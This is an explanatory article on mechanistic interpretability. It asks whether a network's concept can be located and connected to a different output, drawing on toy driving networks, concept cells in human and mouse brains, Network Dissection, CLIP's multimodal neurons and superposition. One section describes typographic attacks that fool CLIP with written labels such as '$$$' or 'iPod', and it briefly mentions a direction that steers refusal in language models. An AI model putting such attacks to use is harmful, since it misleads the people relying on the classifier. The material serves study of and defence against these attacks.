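# Can a concept learned by a neural network be located and connected to a different output?

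## What would it mean to locate a concept in a network and rewire it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and usually passes on only the sums above a threshold. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right, so engineers generally don't know what the network has learned, even though they know how it was trained. For example, a network that stops a car at traffic lights must respond to red lights somehow. Does it contain anything that could be called the concept of a red light, and could someone find that and connect it to a different behaviour? Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies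 such questions by examining a network's internal computations as well as its outputs.

Researchers in this field use "concept" loosely. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. Their examples are a dog, the colour red and words of praise. They add that a network may rely on concepts that people have no word for.

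### A driving network with two numbers

Suppose that a driving network receives a camera image, and that one of its last layers contains two neurons. A neuron is a unit that produces one number for each input. That number is its activation, and the activations of a layer together form a vector. An image of a red light produces the vector (1, 0), and an image of a green light produces (0, 1). Two outputs follow:

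brake = 1 × (first number) + 0 × (second number)

go = 0 × (first number) + 1 × (second number)

The car does whichever scores higher. A red light gives 1 for "brake" and 0 for "go", so the car stops. The vector (1, 0) is the network's representation of a red light, the pattern of activations that carries the information. The weights in the two equations are the readout, which turns a representation into an output.

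Here each concept has its own neuron, but the arithmetic does not require that. Suppose a red light produces the activations (0.6, 0.8) and a green light produces (0.8, −0.6), and "brake" and "go" use those same pairs, respectively, as their weights. For a red light, "brake" scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and "go" scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the car behaves as before. Both neurons are active at a red light, and neither represents it alone. The red light is represented by a direction in the space of possible activations, given by the vector (0.6, 0.8). A faint red light might produce (0.3, 0.4), which has the same direction but half the length, and "brake" would score 0.5.

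*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes a feature's direction from its strength, a number for each input that measures how strongly the feature is present. A layer's activation vector is then the sum of its feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. This is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits its popularity in machine learning to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. If the directions overlap, a layer can store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use the word "feature" for directions, for entries in a learned dictionary and for nodes in a diagram of the computation. In its plainest sense, a feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often along one direction.

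Directions in real networks are seldom as simple as (1, 0). Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. It lies in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads from and adds to. The output words whose scores it raises most include "throttle" (0.93), "brake" (0.87) and "braking" (0.83). Because a throttle and a brake have opposite effects on a vehicle's speed, the direction seems to concern vehicle machinery rather than stopping, and someone who had looked only at "brake" would have misread it.

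### Three ways to make red lead to "go"

Adding a third output makes the differences between the possible changes easier to see. Suppose the car also has a dashboard warning for red lights, which reads the first number too. Before any change, a red light sets brake to 1, go to 0 and warning to 1.

An experimenter can swap red for green by overwriting (1, 0) with (0, 1) while the network processes one image of a red light, then letting the rest of the computation run. "Brake" scores 0, "go" scores 1, and the warning stays off, because everything after that point receives the vector for green. This is called activation patching if the new numbers were recorded from another run. The swap doesn't change the weights, so the car still brakes at the next red light.

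A rewrite changes the weights of the layer that produces the vector. Suppose the previous layer outputs (1, 0) for a red lamp and (0, 1) for a green one, and the original weights copy both numbers. The experimenter replaces them so that the first number is always 0 and the second is the sum of the two incoming numbers. This change is called a rank-one edit. Red and green lamps now both produce (0, 1), so the car drives through every red light, without warning, until someone changes the weights again. The edit also affects anything else the previous layer encodes in the first number. If the brake lights of the car ahead are encoded as (0.5, 0), the edited layer changes this to (0, 0.5), and the car accelerates towards them.

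The last option is to leave the representation alone and change the readout. The experimenter sets both "brake" weights to 0 and both "go" weights to 1. A red light still produces (1, 0), but "brake" now scores 0 and "go" scores 1. This change lasts too, and it also makes the car drive towards the brake lights in front. The dashboard has its own readout, which is unchanged, so it still correctly reports a red light as the car crosses the junction.

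| Change | What the experimenter alters | Inputs affected | Duration | Warning at a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The activations | The one image in that run | One run | Off |
| Rewrite | The weights that produce the vector | Every red light, and anything encoded like one | Until someone edits the weights again | Off |
| Readout change | The weights of "brake" and "go" | Every input that activates the first number | Until someone edits the weights again | On |

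In a network this small, both lasting edits also leave nothing that could trigger the brake. A larger network would have other connections that could trigger it.

Something close to a readout change exists for a real driving network. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a planner that takes the image from a front camera, proposes 50 paths and scores each one. They then froze the planner and trained a small add-on to correct the scores. In one example, the original scorer selected a path that accelerated from a turn lane into a junction against a red light, while the corrected scorer, given the same proposed paths, selected one that stood still. The average gain was small. The error of the selected path fell by 3.44%, and its mean rank among the 50 proposals improved from 16.7 to 15.6. The add-on was trained to correct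 scores in general, not specifically at red lights. It took its input from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. A version that used the raw activations kept 80% of the gain, so most of the useful information was available without the dictionary.

Renaming a feature changes nothing in the network. If a researcher relabels the first neuron from "red light" to "green light", a red light still produces (1, 0) and the car still brakes. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences, recounts how Drew McDermott made a similar criticism of earlier programs that stored knowledge under suggestive English names. His test was to rename a node such as STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 and see whether the programmer still admired the system. In a trained network, people or other models attach the names afterwards,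 so the names are not part of the program. Neuronpedia shows labels from two language models for one GPT-2 feature. One refers to autonomous driving technology in general, the other to the autopilot feature in vehicles. These are different hypotheses about the same numbers, and GPT-2 computes the same output under either.

### When there are two copies of "red"

Now add a neuron elsewhere in the driving network that also produces 1 for a red light and 0 for a green one, and let it feed the brake with some weight *w*:

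brake = (first number) + *w* × (copy)

An experimenter who doesn't know about the copy swaps (1, 0) for (0, 1) as before. "Go" scores 1. "Brake" scores 0 from the original and *w* from the copy. If *w* is 0.5, the car goes and the swap looks like a success. If *w* is 2, the car brakes, so the change fails even though the experimenter found a real representation of red that feeds the brake.

A search can also miss both the original and the copy. Suppose "brake" takes the larger of the two numbers instead of their sum. Setting only the original or only the copy to 0 leaves "brake" at 1, while setting both to 0 brings it down to 0. Someone who disables one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that searches that corrupt activations are known to miss this either-or redundancy.

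In language models, the spare copy sometimes contributes little until the main one fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another, raise the score of the right name. When those heads were removed, the contribution of a set of backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the lead of the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports it for a vision model. So *w* can grow in response to the edit, which means that measuring it once in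 the intact network is not always enough.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a driving planner named GTRS and found several units that respond to a car ahead but differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. They think these units carry partly redundant information. The units influence each of the planner's scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute the effect on the traffic-light score to a correlation in the training data, where a close car in front often means a junction. If they are right, such a planner may slow down at a red light partly because of the stationary car in front of it, and editing only its representation of the light would not remove the car's influence.

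### Four claims in one question

To ask whether someone can locate a concept and connect it to a different output is to ask about four claims at once:

1. Researchers can find the concept, in the sense that some measurable pattern inside the network tracks it.
2. The concept has a single representation.
3. The network uses that representation to produce the output in question.
4. Someone can connect the representation to another output without damage elsewhere.

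Any of these can fail while others hold. A neuron that produces 1 at every red light is easy to find, but if its readout weights are all 0, it has no effect on the output. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, and whether it is usable, meaning in a format that later stages can process. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of an object, but only in a form that needs much further processing. A state can also be both useful and usable without the system using it.

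Some philosophers require more before they say that a network represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that Harding proposed three criteria in 2023, including that the network uses the information for its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation as another. The driving network meets both. If a green light somehow produced (1, 0), the car would brake, and it would be natural to say that the network had mistaken green for red, which is the kind of mistake a swap deliberately causes.

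A network may have other representations of a concept besides the one researchers find. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but other layers may contain unidentified structures that also matter to refusal.

In the driving planner of Gagvani and colleagues, many features that track a reason for stopping have little effect on braking on their own. When the researchers edited a photograph to turn a green light red, a small set of features shifted strongly and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. They also raised individual features directly, for red lights and for added stop signs and pedestrians, and checked whether braking changed as expected from the edited photographs. The direction of the change matched in 61% of cases, where guessing would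 give about 50%, and the correlation between the expected and actual effects was 0.172.

An edit can also damage other parts of the network's behavior. Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three units that they suspected of lowering several scores. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, above the 0.524 of the planner without the autoencoder. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, but the score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538. Switching off units is a simpler edit than connecting a concept to a new output, yet it still changed almost every score the researchers measured.

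## What do brains show about cells that respond to one concept?

Neuroscientists asked whether a single unit can stand for a single concept before mechanistic interpretability existed. They call the idea the "grandmother cell", after a story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT in the late 1960s. In the story, a surgeon erases a patient's concept of "mother" by destroying each of the several thousand brain cells that represent it, then turns to the cells for grandmothers. Critics often attacked a stricter version of the idea, in which exactly one cell represents each concept.

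### One actress in seven photographs

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people whose epilepsy doesn't respond to drugs, to find where the seizures begin. Fine wires at the tips can also pick up the firing of individual brain cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobe of eight such patients. This region is important for memory and includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

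Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made any cell fire, then later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things. A response counted only if the median number of spikes was at least two and more than five standard deviations above the background rate.

Researchers recorded 993 units over 21 sessions. A unit is either a single cell (343 of these) or a small group of cells whose signals the electrode cannot separate (650). Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and they responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. One hippocampal cell fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and for none of the other 80 pictures, some of which showed her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of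 Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not for other people dressed as Catwoman.

To test this selectivity, the researchers calculated how well a unit's firing separated pictures of one person from all the rest. The score equals the probability that a random picture of the person triggers more spikes than a random other picture, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They called a unit invariant only if its score beat the scores for 99 random groups of pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 units passed, with a median score of 0.94, and 30 of these were single cells. Most responded to a particular person, and the others to a landmark, an animal or a food. Eight of the 132 responded selectively to an individual and to that individual's written name.

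One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A small group of cells in that patient's hippocampus fired for photographs of both buildings and for the words "Sydney Opera", so their activity followed what the patient took the building to be. *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2014) reports a more controlled test. Patients saw blends of two familiar faces, one of which made a given cell fire, and the cell's response to the blend closely followed which person the patient reported seeing. The activity of these cells can therefore misrepresent what the patient is looking at, and some philosophers hold that something must be able to misrepresent to count as a representation.

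The responses extend beyond vision. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) contrast such cells with those in the visual cortex, whose graded responses distinguish one image from another. They argue that a full memory combines the person's identity, held in the medial temporal lobe, with sensory detail held elsewhere. If so, even a cell that fires for Halle Berry in any form holds only part of what the patient knows about her. Researchers later compared units in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, with these "concept cells".

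### Why an "Aniston cell" is one of many

A cell that responds to one person out of 100 pictures may respond to many others that nobody showed. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this into a calculation. Let *a* be the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that make a given cell fire. If the cell responds to *s* of *S* pictures, and every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand, the probability density of *a* afterwards is proportional to

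*a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*)

If a cell responds to one of 100 pictures, this curve peaks at 1% and has a mean of about 2%. At those rates, the cell would fire for 100 or 200 things in a person who recognises 10,000, although the experiment found only one.

The calculation for whole sessions also includes the cells that responded to nothing. Across 1,425 units from 11 patients, the mean value of *a* was 0.54%. Waydo and colleagues assumed that the region has about a billion cells and that a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 objects. On those figures, a typical picture activates about five million cells, and each cell responds to between 50 and 150 objects.

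The 0.54% estimate is rough. With it, the model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the real sessions averaged 8. The researchers treat the estimate as an upper bound because they showed pictures that patients knew well and their electrodes missed cells that stayed silent. They add that the responsive cells may signal that something is recent or familiar rather than what it is.

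The argument against one cell per concept holds despite these doubts. If only one cell in a billion stood for Jennifer Aniston, recording 47 units per session would include that cell about once in 20 million sessions. A looser theory, that each concept has many cells but each cell stands for only one concept, is harder to rule out because no experiment can show a patient everything. The evidence still leans against it. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object, and the Aniston cell responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, the next day.

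Part of the remaining dispute is about words. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, replied to Bowers, who had argued that single-cell studies do not support distributed representations. Barwich, in *The Value of Failure in Science*, describes the grandmother cell as an idea that never succeeded and gave way to sparse coding, in which a small set of cells represents each thing. A published commentary on Barwich's paper objects that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same, and that a cell whose activity has its own meaning cannot belong to a population code. But an observer can infer from one cell's activity that the patient sees Aniston even if millions of other cells also indicate it, in which case Lettvin's surgeon would need to find them all.

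Recent human recordings suggest even wider sharing for broad categories. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) covers 721 hippocampal neurons in 24 groups, recorded during a memory task with five categories of picture. The researchers fitted models to decode the category from the neurons' firing. According to the preprint, only 19% to 28% of the neurons, on average, contributed nothing to decoding a given category, though this share varied greatly between groups. Most neurons that did contribute were informative only at certain moments. These results are compatible with the earlier estimate of under 1%, because a neuron can help a decoder with far weaker activity than a five-standard-deviation response, and a category is broader than a person. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the patient's brain uses the same neurons to identify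 the category.

### A fear of the wrong room

The human studies only recorded the cells, so finding out what their firing causes requires other experiments, which have been done on mice. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) used genetically modified mice and a virus to tag brain cells by their activity. When a mouse's food doesn't contain the antibiotic doxycycline, cells that become active produce a light-sensitive protein. Restoring the drug stops the tagging, and blue light from an optical fibre can later make the tagged cells fire.

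The mice explored a harmless room, A, while the researchers tagged active cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. The next day the mice received foot shocks in a different room, B, while light reactivated the cells from room A. Afterwards the eight mice froze in room A but not in an unfamiliar room, C. Six control mice without the light-sensitive protein did not develop this fear. In a second experiment the mice had visited both A and C before the shocks, and light reactivated only the cells from A. These mice also feared A but not C.

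The new association weakened a real one. Mice that received the light during the shocks later froze less in room B than mice that received the shocks alone.

The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The cells activated by rooms A and C overlapped by about 1% in the dentate gyrus but by 30% in CA1. If overlap alone mattered, the mice should have feared both rooms, but they feared neither. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 relies more on the timing of its activity than on which cells are active. In an earlier experiment, another group tagged cells across the whole forebrain, and the mice recalled the fear only when cues from both rooms occurred together.

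### Switching fear and reward

Room A had no strong association before the shocks. *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram* (Redondo, Kim and colleagues, 2014) tested whether an existing association could be reversed. An engram is the physical trace of a memory, here the tagged cells. The researchers tagged cells in either the dentate gyrus or the basolateral amygdala, which can drive both fear and attraction.

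On day 3, the researchers tagged cells that were active while male mice received foot shocks or spent two hours with a female. On day 5, the mice explored a box where light reactivated the tagged cells only at one end. Mice tagged during the shocks avoided that end, and mice tagged with the female spent more time there, whichever brain region was tagged. On day 7, the light reactivated the same cells while each mouse had the other experience, and on day 9 the researchers tested whether its response to the light had reversed.

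| Tagged region | First experience, then second | Mice with light-sensitive cells | Controls without the protein | New response to the light on day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentate gyrus | Fear, then reward | 16 | 27 | Attraction |
| Dentate gyrus | Reward, then fear | 17 | 27 | Avoidance |
| Amygdala | Fear, then reward | 19 | 27 | None |
| Amygdala | Reward, then fear | 30 | 29 | None |

Light on day 7 without the second experience did not switch the response. Both switches were significant at the 5% level, though the switch from reward to fear was only narrowly so. In other groups of mice, the original response to the light weakened when the tags were in the dentate gyrus and stayed the same when they were in the amygdala.

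The change also affected behaviour that didn't depend on the light. The mice went back to the room where they had first received shocks, which they hadn't entered since. Those with switched dentate gyrus cells froze less than before. Those with tags in the amygdala froze more.

To see what had changed, Redondo and colleagues tagged cells in the dentate gyrus and amygdala, and later stimulated only the dentate gyrus. After the switching procedure, this activated fewer of the originally tagged amygdala cells than in control mice. The total number of active amygdala cells was about the same, which suggests that the dentate gyrus cells now activated a partly different set. In terms of the driving network, this looks more like a readout change than a rewrite, because the cells for the place still fire but lead to a different response. The amygdala cells resemble the network's "brake" output, which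 still means "brake" if someone activates it at a green light.

Redondo and colleagues concluded that individual amygdala cells are hardwired for fear or reward. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, supports this with evidence that genetically distinct cells in the front and back of the basolateral amygdala encode negative and positive value. The difference between the amygdala and the hippocampus may be less clear, because *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* (Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues, 2022) reports that hippocampal cells also separate positive and negative memories. The 2026 review leaves open whether the dentate gyrus does so.

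### Sight in the hearing cortex

Mriganka Sur's group changed a brain area's inputs rather than its outputs. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which damages part of a newborn ferret's visual system and cuts the fibres that carry sound signals to the thalamus, a region that relays sensory signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory part of the thalamus, which sends signals to the auditory cortex.

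*Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) recounts a follow-up in which the group trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The researchers destroyed the normal visual relay so that the ferrets relied mainly on the new route, and the ferrets still recognised lights as visual. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, which is good evidence that they had been using that cortex. The article disputes the stronger claim that the auditory cortex had become a visual one. Detecting a light requires only that the area registers a signal, and the test did not show that the ferrets could use the area to distinguish the orientation of lines, the new function that others had attributed to it.

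### From brains to artificial networks

The mouse experiments support the idea that a representation can stay in the same place while its effects change, and that success depends on where researchers intervene. Proposals to attach an AI's motivation to a concept need something similar. But in the mice, the researchers supplied the light and the second experience, and the brain adjusted its own connections. A trained network with fixed weights doesn't adjust itself, so someone has to calculate new weights or train it further. The ferrets' brains had even more opportunity to adjust, because they developed with the new input from birth.

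Researchers can record an artificial network more completely than a brain. Quian Quiroga and colleagues sampled about 47 units per session from a region with perhaps a billion cells, and *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes the initial picture screening as crucial to finding concept cells. In an artificial network, a researcher can read every activation and test the network on millions of inputs, so a copy of a concept that a search missed is at least among the activations the researcher can read.

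The cells in the two kinds of experiment are also defined differently. The human cells respond to a person across photographs and words, but nobody redirected them. Researchers did redirect the mouse cells, which were tagged because they were active during one episode. In the fear experiments, that episode included a particular box, its almond-like smell and four shocks, and the tag doesn't show which of these a cell responded to. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* adds that it is unclear whether artificially reactivating tagged cells brings back the same content as natural recall.

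## Does a single neuron in an image network stand for a single concept?

Researchers who can read every activation in an image network still have to work out what each neuron responds to. One way is to search a large collection for the images that activate the neuron most. Another is feature visualisation, where a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Researchers can also compare the parts of an image where the neuron is active with regions that people have outlined and named, such as "sky" or "wheel". That comparison suits convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same weights at every position of the image, so its activations form a map.

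### Scoring neurons against named regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this comparison into a score. They combined several sets of labelled images that cover more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of positions, across all the images, where its activation was highest. They then measured how well the marked area matched the area labelled with each concept:

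overlap score = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both)

A perfect match scores 1, but the researchers called a unit a detector if it scored above 0.04. Two areas of equal size reach that score when about 8% of each overlaps the other. The 0.5% rule also keeps scores low. If a concept covers 5% of all positions, no unit can score above 0.1 for it. The researchers gave each unit only its best-matching label, even if it scored above 0.04 for several concepts. *Network Dissection* therefore wasn't designed to find neurons with several meanings, as *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) points out.

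People checked the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image network, that was trained to recognise scenes. For the units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the space of activations. They rotated the space, which replaced the 256 units of that last layer with random mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single neurons in this layer therefore matched named concepts much better than arbitrary directions did.

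### Switching off the snow detector

A match between a unit and a concept doesn't show that the network uses the unit. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested this in VGG-16, a larger network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer responded to aeroplanes, although no training label named aeroplanes as objects. On a separate set of images, this unit alone distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

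The researchers then set units to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how much worse it recognised each kind of scene. When they removed units one at a time, recognition of ski resorts suffered most from losing the four that detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units switched off | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
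|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average. So the network used these units, but it recognised a ski resort from a combination of them. The units that mattered to the most scenes also tended to match named concepts best, so editing a widely used snow detector would affect other snowy scenes too. Some concepts, including "aeroplane" and "head", had more than one unit.

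### Photographs, drawings and written words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons on CLIP's image side that respond to the same concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic-book drawings of the character and to an image of the word "spider". The paper compares it to the human neuron that fired for Halle Berry's face and name. A person detector in an older network, Inception v1, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

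Labels like "Spider-Man neuron" describe a neuron's strongest responses best. For a Donald Trump neuron, the researchers sorted about 650 images by hand, including images that did not produce the strongest responses. Over 90% of the images that activated the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The neuron also responded, though more weakly, to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

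CLIP is easy to fool because it responds to written words. OpenAI describes a finance neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, adding several dollar signs to a picture of a poodle activates this neuron, and CLIP classifies the dog as a piggy bank. CLIP also classifies an apple with a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI calls these typographic attacks.

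To measure how often added text changes the network's answer, the researchers printed text at eight places on each of 1,000 test images, changing about 7% to 8% of the pixels. The top answer became "waste container" in 95.4% of cases with "trash", "great white shark" in 62.2% with "shark", and "piggy bank" in 36.4% with "$$$".

The finance neuron is a single representation that different inputs can activate. It sends later layers the same kind of signal whether the image contains a piggy bank or dollar signs, so its signal alone doesn't distinguish the two. Similarly, if a red lamp and the word "red" on a billboard both produced (1, 0) in the driving network, connecting that vector to "go" would change the car's response to both.

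The attacks don't prove that one neuron causes each mistake, because adding text to an image can change thousands of other activations. Goh and colleagues found the "$$$" and "trash" attacks by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text, but they found the "iPod" attack by trying out short class names, so the apple isn't evidence of an iPod neuron. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a more direct test for emotions. The researchers raised the activation of the main neuron for an emotion while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score of the matching emotion word went up.

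The routes may also be separable before they meet, since *Dyslexify* (2025) reports a defence that switches off the attention heads carrying written text. The sharing is limited, because all of these neurons are on CLIP's image side, where "text" means words visible in a picture. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that image and caption vectors occupy separate regions, connected by pairs of related concepts rather than by concepts common to both.

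### Cats, cars and the missing San Francisco neuron

Goh and colleagues inspected 50 neurons from the layer where they found most of their examples. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, meaning that those neurons responded to several unrelated things. They couldn't yet interpret the other 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere between 64% and 88%.

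One unit in Inception v1 responds to both cats' heads and cars. Researchers concluded that it responds to two separate things, because feature visualisation produced a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car. Other neurons that seem to have two meanings may respond to something the two have in common, as this one would if it detected a likeness between cats' eyes and headlights. CLIP has neurons with stranger combinations of meanings, such as one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Their spellings overlap, and the neuron may have kept all three meanings from a stage of training when the network couldn't yet distinguish the words.

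Many concepts have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises, and many emotions, by combinations of neurons. "Bored", for example, is roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy". OpenAI reports that CLIP often recognised staff members' photographs of San Francisco, but nobody could find a San Francisco neuron or a simple combination such as "California" plus "city". For older image networks, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) cites Net2Vec, a 2018 method whose developers recommended combining 16 units to represent an object.

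### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed that a single neuron can have several unrelated meanings because networks store features in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, A and B, and has to store three features: cat, car and snow. Their directions can be spread evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

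cat = (0.5, 0.87)

car = (0.5, −0.87)

snow = (−1, 0)

Neuron A produces 0.5 for both a cat and a car, so it is polysemantic. The network can still distinguish the two by using both neurons. To score a feature, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds the products. An image of a cat alone gives cat a score of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, car a score of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and snow a score of −0.5.

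The scores for the absent features are interference. The network's last step sets negative scores to zero, so here the interference does no harm. It does when several features occur together:

| In the image | Activations of A and B | Cat | Car | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat, car and snow | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the image contains a cat and a car, each appears at half strength. When it contains all three features, the activations cancel out, so the network can't distinguish the image from an empty one.

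This arrangement works well when the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of images, only about 2% of cat images also contain a car or snow, compared with 75% if each appears in half of all images. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks that had two dimensions to represent five features. The networks stored only the two most important features when all five were always present, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

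Setting negative scores to zero is essential. In a network that does not do this, leaving out one of three equally important features adds 1 to the error measure that Elhage and colleagues use. Storing all three adds the square of −0.5 for each of the six ways one feature can disturb another, or 1.5 in total, so dropping one is better. If the network does set negative scores to zero and only one feature is present at a time, storing all three adds no error.

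Superposition also complicates editing. Adding the cat direction to the activations for a car unintentionally lowers the car's score from 1 to 0.5. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, with room for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions, so the interference between any two features can be far smaller. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their experiments, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network. They considered it very unclear how far their results would generalise.

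### Single neurons in newer models

More recent work has found polysemantic neurons in many kinds of model, and Barez and colleagues treat them as a common finding in their 2026 survey. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced how each neuron affects CLIP's output through later attention heads. Each neuron had a significant effect for fewer than 2% of images, yet often corresponded to unrelated concepts such as ships and cars, much like the human cells that may each respond to 50 or more objects. The researchers used these accidental links between concepts to generate images that CLIP misclassified, without needing a written label.

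Some neurons appear to stand for a single concept. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined the 50 samples that activated each neuron most strongly. One neuron responded only to lamps, and another to aeroplanes and airports in both images and text. But a third responded to both donuts and carrots. A neuron that looks specific in its top 50 samples may also respond more weakly to other concepts.

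*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a unit by how similar the images that activate it are. In each of five places tested in a large CLIP model, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best units of sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations scored between 0.57 and 1. However, most of these original units were coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues don't count such coordinates as neurons, because no activation function acts on them one by one and there is no particular reason for training to align features with them. The result is therefore weak evidence about the kind of neurons that Goh and colleagues studied.

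Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split polysemantic units in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They collected the image patches that most strongly activated a unit and checked which units in the previous layer had driven each response. If different groups of earlier units had driven different responses, they divided the incoming weights to give each group its own subunit. The subunits' activations add up exactly to the original unit's activation, so the model's outputs don't change. One unit split into two subunits and another into four. A score for how well a unit's top images belong together rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.85 for the subunits. Sparse autoencoders scored between 19.32 and 56.92, so some did worse than the original units.

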